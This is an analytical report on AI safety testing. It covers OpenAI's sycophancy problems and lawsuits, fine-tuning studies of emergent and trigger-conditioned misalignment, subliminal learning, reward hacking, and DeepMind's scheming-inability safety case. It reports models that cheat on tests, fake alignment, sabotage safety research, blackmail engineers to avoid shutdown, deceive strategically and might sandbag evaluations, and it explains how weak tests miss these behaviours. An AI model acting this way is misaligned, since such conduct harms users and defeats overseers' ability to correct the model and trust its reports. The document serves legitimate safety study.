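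A release in August 2026 raised further doubts about the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for new default models, reports on simulated long conversations in which users pushed the model towards bad responses. On self-harm, 96.7% of the previous model's responses complied with policy, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of violations tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the change statistically significant, but it had seen no increase in bad responses in online tests with users. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

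As in April 2025, a proxy measurement looked bad, tests with users looked good, and the company launched. But OpenAI had not promised that every bad proxy result would block a release. The simulated conversations were unusually hard, and Sol still did better on them than GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier model that scored 81.6%. OpenAI also disclosed the problem at launch, but it did not give the size of the online experiment, and a small one could easily have missed an increase in something so rare. The card also has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing the results.

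OpenAI has gone further with its more powerful models. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it widely inside the company. The tests mainly check whether the model respects security restrictions and stays within its authority, not whether it flatters people. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

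### The lawsuits

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). This allegation concerns the release of GPT-4o itself, not just the April update.

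By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of them concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after the rollback. The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability and would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

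Eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their claim that the company rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. No one disputes that the company tracked how often people came back to ChatGPT, but that does not prove it wanted the chatbot to flatter them, and its quick withdrawal of HH is some evidence that it did not. OpenAI has admitted testing failures, but these do not establish whether the April update, or any other version, caused a particular death.

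### Quick corrections and slow harms

OpenAI's conduct in April 2025 has a reasonable defence. No tests can anticipate everything, and the company found the fault through real use and began to reverse the update within four days of starting the rollout.

Blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would also block good updates. Suppose that testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, and that 5% of all updates are bad. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 12% chance of being bad, so about 88% of the blocked updates would have been fine. OpenAI has not published how often its testers complain about updates that turn out well, so the real risk could be higher or lower. A 12% risk would justify spending a few days testing an update, but not abandoning it.

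The defence is weaker for harms that develop slowly. Users noticed the April flattery quickly because it was absurd, and they could post examples. A person who is gradually losing touch with reality may not complain, and may like the chatbot more. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the April update. Because reporters collected these cases individually, the cases cannot show how common such crises are or how often ChatGPT causes them.

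In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap. These counts include people who would have been ill anyway, and automated detection of rare conditions produces many false alarms. The estimates measure how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not how many ChatGPT makes worse.

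Signs this rare are hard to detect in a small A/B test. Suppose OpenAI gives a new model to 10,000 people for a week and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. At a rate of 0.07%, about seven people in the old model's group would show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new model doubled the rate, its group would have about 14. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(7 + 14), or 4.6, so a gap of seven could easily be due to chance. A model that doubled the rate would therefore probably pass the test, even if somebody was looking for the signs and they appeared within a week.

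In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this correlation does not show that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users. But it should have made OpenAI careful about treating more frequent use as a sign of a better model, as it did when it counted users' daily returns in favour of HH.

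OpenAI could have used the warnings in one user's conversations with ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT spent nearly a month convincing Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read over a million words of the case and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks reported psychological harm to customer support, he received advice on changing the name that ChatGPT called him. He wrote again, and support sent a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A company that counted only the complaints its support team recognised as serious would have missed this one.

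Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that checking individual responses cannot establish that a system is safe for sustained use. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each response may be sympathetic and acceptable, but together they make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens. They also acknowledge that repeated use can help people, for instance by making them less lonely for a while, so researchers have to specify in advance which outcome would count as harm.

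OpenAI now checks every response in its simulated long conversations, whereas its standard tests cover only the last one. This should catch a model that gives in to the user after many messages. But a simulated user cannot grow isolated over six months. To find out whether real users do, a developer would have to assign people at random to the old or the new model and follow both groups for months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year, so at that pace it would often have replaced both models before the results came in.

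## Fine-tuning experiments in which narrow tests missed broad changes

The April 2025 ChatGPT update changed a disposition that OpenAI had no release test for. One case cannot show how often that happens, so researchers have run experiments. They fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, chosen set of data) and then test it on subjects the data did not cover.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

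Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2025, and *Nature* carried it in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. According to Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

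The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. On eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Neither figure estimates how often the model would misbehave with real users, who ask different questions.

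Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users in its data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect apparently depended on the kind of assistant the answers implied, one that inserts security vulnerabilities into the work of people who trust it.

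*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that acts like a bad character the model can already play. When the researchers removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens an existing character, that would help explain why a few thousand coding tasks can affect answers about money or history.

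### Models that misbehave only on cue

In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have passed the model.

A trigger can form without anyone planting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, since real training data is rarely all bad. They then asked the standard eight questions twice, once on their own and once with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

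| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Each test consisted of 800 answers, 100 to each of the eight questions. For GPT-4o, a rate below 0.4% means at most three misaligned answers, while the Python format produced about 180 with the 20% mixture. Even a model whose training data contained only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers in that format.

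A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, one of which mentions being bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

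They also retested the control that had learned from insecure code for teaching purposes. With plain questions, GPT-4.1 trained on that data still had a rate near zero. With a prompt that resembled the teaching requests, its rate rose to 7.1%, while GPT-4o's was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. The original finding was correct for the prompts Betley and colleagues had used, but those prompts were poor at detecting what the training had done to GPT-4.1.

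A developer can make the tests more sensitive with little extra work by copying the format and subjects of the training data into the test prompts. This works best when the developer already suspects a particular part of the data, because a production data set contains many formats and subjects, and any of them could be the cue that triggers the changed behavior.

### What eight questions leave out

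A test can also miss a change because it asks about the wrong behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with roughly 400 test items for each. They fine-tuned eight models with downloadable weights on 13 data sets chosen to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

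Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

Δ is the increase in a bad behaviour after training, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceives on 60% of the test items before training and on 77% afterwards, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. Google's Gemma-4-31B had an average Δ of about 0.43 on deception, but only 0.08 across all eight behaviours.

Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 models Betley's eight questions. The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, yet discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Those trained on one set of bad mathematics answers also scored zero, but deception had shifted by 0.31. Scores on the eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with how much a model had changed overall, but were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour,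 and the largest of these differences usually concerned deception.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) described the same problem a year earlier in versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of their coding tasks. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The researchers suspected subtler changes, so they ran three deception tests on each model, and five of the six scores rose substantially.

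### Misalignment from cheating on coding tasks

When a program scores a model's work during reinforcement learning, the model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might write code that exits before the tests run.

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models how to cheat on coding tasks and then trained them on tasks where the cheats succeeded. The models learned to cheat, and they also became willing to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims, none of which the training tasks had rewarded. The researchers then gave a model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer who ran only the chat-style tests would have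 concluded that the safety training had worked.

Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models had a similar gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training environments were conversations without tools. In fictional tests with tools, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later added tool descriptions to those environments, although the tasks did not need them, and misbehaviour in the tests fell substantially.

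Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions failed and the model had to cheat to earn the reward. For comparison, they trained other models on a version with the loopholes closed. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it framed a colleague for breaking trading rules. The score rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The five runs with cheating ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36.

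Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the spread to other behavior, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found. The model still cheated, but otherwise it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character. However, another team that tried to replicate the Anthropic study found no measurable benefit from this remedy.

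Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. In tests, it then endorsed this idea far more than the original model did, even under hostile prompts and in debate. But after the model learned to cheat, the four runs trained with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without them. If the documents had made no difference, the probability of such a complete split in that direction would have been 1 in 126. One of the ten measures had already worsened before the model learned to cheat, but the result held without it. The model's good answers before the last stage of training were therefore a misleading guide to that stage's effects, which is a reason to test the finished model rather than an earlier version.

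### Traits that pass through filtered numbers

Developers can also try to prevent bad changes by checking the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case where that would not help, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists (10,000 in Nief and colleagues' own experiments) and ask it for its favourite animal. The student is more likely to name the cat than before, although its training data never mentions cats. Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student.

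Cloud and colleagues saw the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and a small Qwen model from Alibaba, but not when the teacher and student started from different base models. One hypothesis is that making certain numbers more likely in a network also makes certain unrelated words more likely. These accidental links would differ between networks, so a student with a different base model could not pick up the trait from the numbers.

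Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its "rank". Before fine-tuning, their Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 1.0% at rank 2. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1 at all. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers the GPT models.

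The effect also depends on the system prompt. The 50.4% figure comes from a test with the same system prompt as in training; without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%. The gap was larger when the researchers trained the student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It then named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. This dependence makes accidental transmission less likely to matter in practice, but it also means a tester using the wrong prompt could miss the effect.

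These experiments limit what a company can conclude from reading a customer's fine-tuning data. A reviewer could read all 10,000 lists without finding any mention of cats. A reviewer who read only the assistant's answers could not distinguish Betley's insecure code from the control with the teaching requests, because the answers were identical. Data can also look harmless when each example is read on its own. In a later experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, Betley's team trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that each matched a fact about Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. All 90 questions included the same formatting instruction. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned when the prompt included that instruction, but otherwise behaved normally.

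Reading the data is still worthwhile, because it would catch the poisoned recipes. A reviewer can also ask where the data came from. Subliminal learning is mainly a concern for text that a model wrote, because human writing doesn't come from a teacher model. Model-written text includes a chatbot's past conversations, which a developer may use to train a successor with the same base model. But finding nothing wrong in the data is only weak evidence of how the trained model will behave, so the company has to test the model before and after training.

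### Fine-tunes that changed little

Many models do not become misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, which showed its largest increase in misalignment, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. They then fine-tuned 12 models with downloadable weights on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned both times, and three more did so once.

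The two consistent cases had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Their most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, had only 14 billion parameters, though it also lost nearly seven points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced capability. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any of the 13 data sets, and its rate of bad answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%. This may be because LoRA reached less of its unusual architecture, so another training method could affect it more. The two studies used different data and tests, and nobody can yet tell from a model's size alone whether it is at risk.

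Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, at least one copy had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet significantly misaligned. Developers could stop training early with almost no extra work, but they would need a test for misalignment to know when to stop. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

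### Repairs and how far they reach

Further training can also repair most of the damage. Dubiński and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers to plain questions fell almost to zero. In the Python format the rate was 0.41%, above the original model's 0% but far below the rates in the table. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude, working on its own, had found training fixes for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it was asked to reduce, without loss of capability. Those improvements were measured on benchmarks already built for each fault, so they do not help with a fault that nobody has noticed.

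Training meant to correct a model can also improve its test results more than its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove Claude Sonnet 4's tendency to blackmail and sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

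Training on examples that looked nothing like the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The effects of good training can therefore spread beyond its subject, as those of bad training do. Earlier training also affects how they spread. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on first.

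Developers cannot count on training to spread in this way. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the success of the advice data, which was the best of many data sets that Kutasov and colleagues tried. A developer who has tried only one should expect less, and should check the result in situations unlike the training data.

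### How common is unmeasured change?

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on insecure code in 24 runs, seven of which (29%) produced significant broad misalignment. This figure is not an estimate of the chance that an ordinary update changes a model's disposition, because they used data already known to cause the effect, and developers do not normally train on thousands of answers that betray the user. None of the studies above randomly sampled its fine-tunes from updates that a company planned to release.

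The control models resemble ordinary updates more closely. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on a harmless counterpart with the same prompts and good answers, and the average change in behaviour was near zero. Even if none of these 96 fine-tunes (12 data sets on each of eight models) had changed the model's behaviour, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate of such changes would be about 3%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the fine-tunes share models and prompts. However, Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

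Bad behaviour in a released model need not come from a change during later training. In Anthropic's own investigation, Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of Claude 4's training had encouraged blackmail. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from its pretraining data, including science fiction about AI. In their experiments, later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvements they had made.

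A rough estimate for an ordinary update needs three quantities. Let q be the chance that its training contains something that rewards or demonstrates bad conduct, h the chance that this spreads to other behaviour, and b the chance of a broad change when the training contains nothing of the kind. Then

P(broad change) = qh + (1 − q)b.

Take h = 29% from the insecure-code runs and b = 1%, which is a guess consistent with the controls.

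| Chance that the training contains something bad (q) | Chance of a broad change |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 15% |

The answer depends mostly on q, which none of these experiments measured. If an update involves reinforcement learning, q is probably not close to zero because, as Jose and Stastny note, the rewards are imperfect and models find ways to exploit them. A developer can reduce its uncertainty about q by checking how often the model cheated during training.

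The value of h is also uncertain. It comes from models fine-tuned with LoRA on one kind of bad data and tested without cues from that data. Such a test would miss models like those that misbehaved only in the Python format, and h counts only the changes that the test classes as misalignment. Questions about violence or enslaving humanity would probably not have detected the flattery in the April 2025 update, so the chance of some unmeasured change in disposition is higher than the table suggests.

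## Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

A developer that cannot rule out a bad change in a model's disposition can try to show that the model is incapable of serious harm anyway. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. They were concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Most of their evidence came from tests the model had failed.

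### The argument

Phuong and colleagues presented their reasoning as a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases for systems built to a precise specification. AI developers have a harder task, because they discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

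DeepMind's case has two premises:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment, and stealth is its ability to get around oversight unnoticed. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were inclined to. DeepMind therefore did not have to show that the model was honest or well-intentioned, which would have been much harder.

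To support the first premise, Phuong and colleagues described how a model used inside the company might do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. To support the second, they ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly overall, and they concluded that it was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. But current models succeeded 35–56% of the time in a test of whether they could sway people's decisions without anyone noticing.

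### The outside review

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

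Each reviewer first read the case independently and noted doubts. The team then checked the logic claim by claim, mapped the system the case was supposed to cover and traced ways that system might cause severe harm. Finally, the team weighed the test results and wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind had clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

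Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and releasing the tests. They listed 20 doubts, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. Outsiders could find the other ten because DeepMind had written down each step of its argument. Reviewers have almost nothing to check in a summary such as "no safety issues found."

The reviewers had trouble working out what the case covered. Its main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which includes many kinds of harm besides scheming. Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, where a mistake could do far more damage because the company has about 185,000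 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document about the model, cites the case, but DeepMind later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper but are appropriate if a company relies on the paper when it releases a model.

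### Severe harm without stealth

The first premise depends on a comparison with human employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to succeed. In their diagram, they cited "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

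Barrett and colleagues offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change reached live systems through a privileged route, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

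Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's failure is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. Both were accidents, though, and someone who plants a fault deliberately needs some stealth to make it look like a normal change. The examples therefore show that a model might need much less than top human-level stealth, but not that it would need none.

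The reviewers also described accidents involving AI. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access, and the agent might then make a change that brings down Google's cloud services. The reviewers considered such accidents moderately plausible without additional safeguards, and an agent would need neither situational awareness nor stealth to cause one. These accidents count against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram but not against the narrower claim about scheming, because they don't involve scheming.

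A more general weakness is that models differ from employees in ways that matter for oversight. They work faster, can produce more than people have time to review, and may repeat one flaw across many copies. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these differences but had not shown that its oversight would work despite them.

### What the failed tests measured

Many of the 16 tests overlapped. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness depended on the model noticing that a configuration setting stood in the way of a task. The reviewers put the number of distinct tests at about three. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim.

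A model could also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as poor planning or clumsy use of tools. Most of the situational awareness tests were each confined to a single session, whereas a deployed model may learn about its surroundings from stored notes and earlier work.

The reviewers divide a deployed system into 11 components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. They wrote that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. That is somewhat overstated, because the tests gave the model tools and an environment, and elsewhere the reviewers say that DeepMind "mainly" tested the model alone. Still, a model that seems unaware of its surroundings in a test may learn about them in use, for example when an employee pastes internal documents into the prompt.

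The results are also uninformative if the model deliberately underperformed, known as sandbagging, because a capable model could then look incapable. Testers have since found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind had offered no argument to rule out sandbagging, though they did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done it.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. To use invented figures, suppose a model has a 20% prior chance of having basic situational awareness. A model that has it and tries will pass the tests 90% of the time, and a model without it will pass 5% of the time.

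| Chance that a capable model tries | Sensitivity of the tests | Chance that a model is capable after failing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 12.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Sandbagging also weakens the apparent advantage of having two requirements. Suppose that, after the tests, there is a 10% chance that the model has situational awareness and a 10% chance that it has top human-level stealth. The chance that it has both is only 1% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 10% if a single cause, such as sandbagging, made the model fail both sets of tests.

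Honest failures can mislead too, as GPT-4's early failures at Minecraft did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a similar example from computer security. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. When a model fails a test, it is still less likely to have the capability, but how much less depends on how hard the testers tried.

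Barrett and colleagues similarly judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tasks in the tests, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They did not turn these judgements into probabilities, because the necessary estimates would have been too subjective.

### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind used the argument again for Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model solved three of the 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, though it also gives the number of stealth challenges as five. Outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind replied that this might affect users but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model lacked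 sufficient stealth and situational awareness.

The testers had measured a bad disposition, and DeepMind discounted it because the model failed capability tests. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it made the quality of those tests more important. DeepMind had also run them on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final version to score similarly because other tests showed no material change in capability.

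Three months later, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were uneven and its stealth was about the same, so it stayed below the alert threshold. The argument that the model could not scheme still held if it lacked stealth, but the situational awareness results now supported it less.

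The reviewers had reason to expect this, because situational awareness makes a model more useful. Developers are therefore working to increase an ability that the safety case relies on models lacking. Phuong and colleagues had allowed for change by limiting their case to immediate successors within four months, and DeepMind did test the later models. But a time limit leaves open which test result would invalidate the argument.

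Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, sets a new "tracked" level for these abilities. A model reaches this level when DeepMind "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. DeepMind may also consider the model's dispositions.

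In principle, this rule puts the burden of proof on the company, because doubt is enough to trigger action, but its effect depends on what DeepMind accepts as ruling the danger out. If a model's failure on a few tests is enough, the new wording changes little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised an earlier version of the framework for not spelling out what would count as ability or inability. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model had reached the level.

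Google DeepMind has since given sandbagging more attention. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### No failures in 300 trials

Even if a model is trying and the tests are realistic, a limited number of trials can only rule out fairly common behaviour. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures at all is

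P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability equals 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a run without failures would be even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. Over ten million conversations with users, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 failures.

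| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures at that rate in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. A developer may have other evidence that failures are rare, such as years of experience with similar models. But the 300 trials alone cannot reliably distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand conversations. The second model would pass all 300 about 74% of the time, so the test's sensitivity to it is about 26%.

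The same rule applies to capability tests, but there the tester counts successes at a dangerous task. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at its stealth and situational awareness challenges. If a model failed all 50 attempts at a challenge, the upper bound on its success rate on that challenge would be 5.8%.

Whether a 5.8% success rate is dangerous depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose that a model keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody catches it, and that overseers notice a failed attempt with probability d. Its chance of eventually succeeding is

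p / [p + (1 − p)d].

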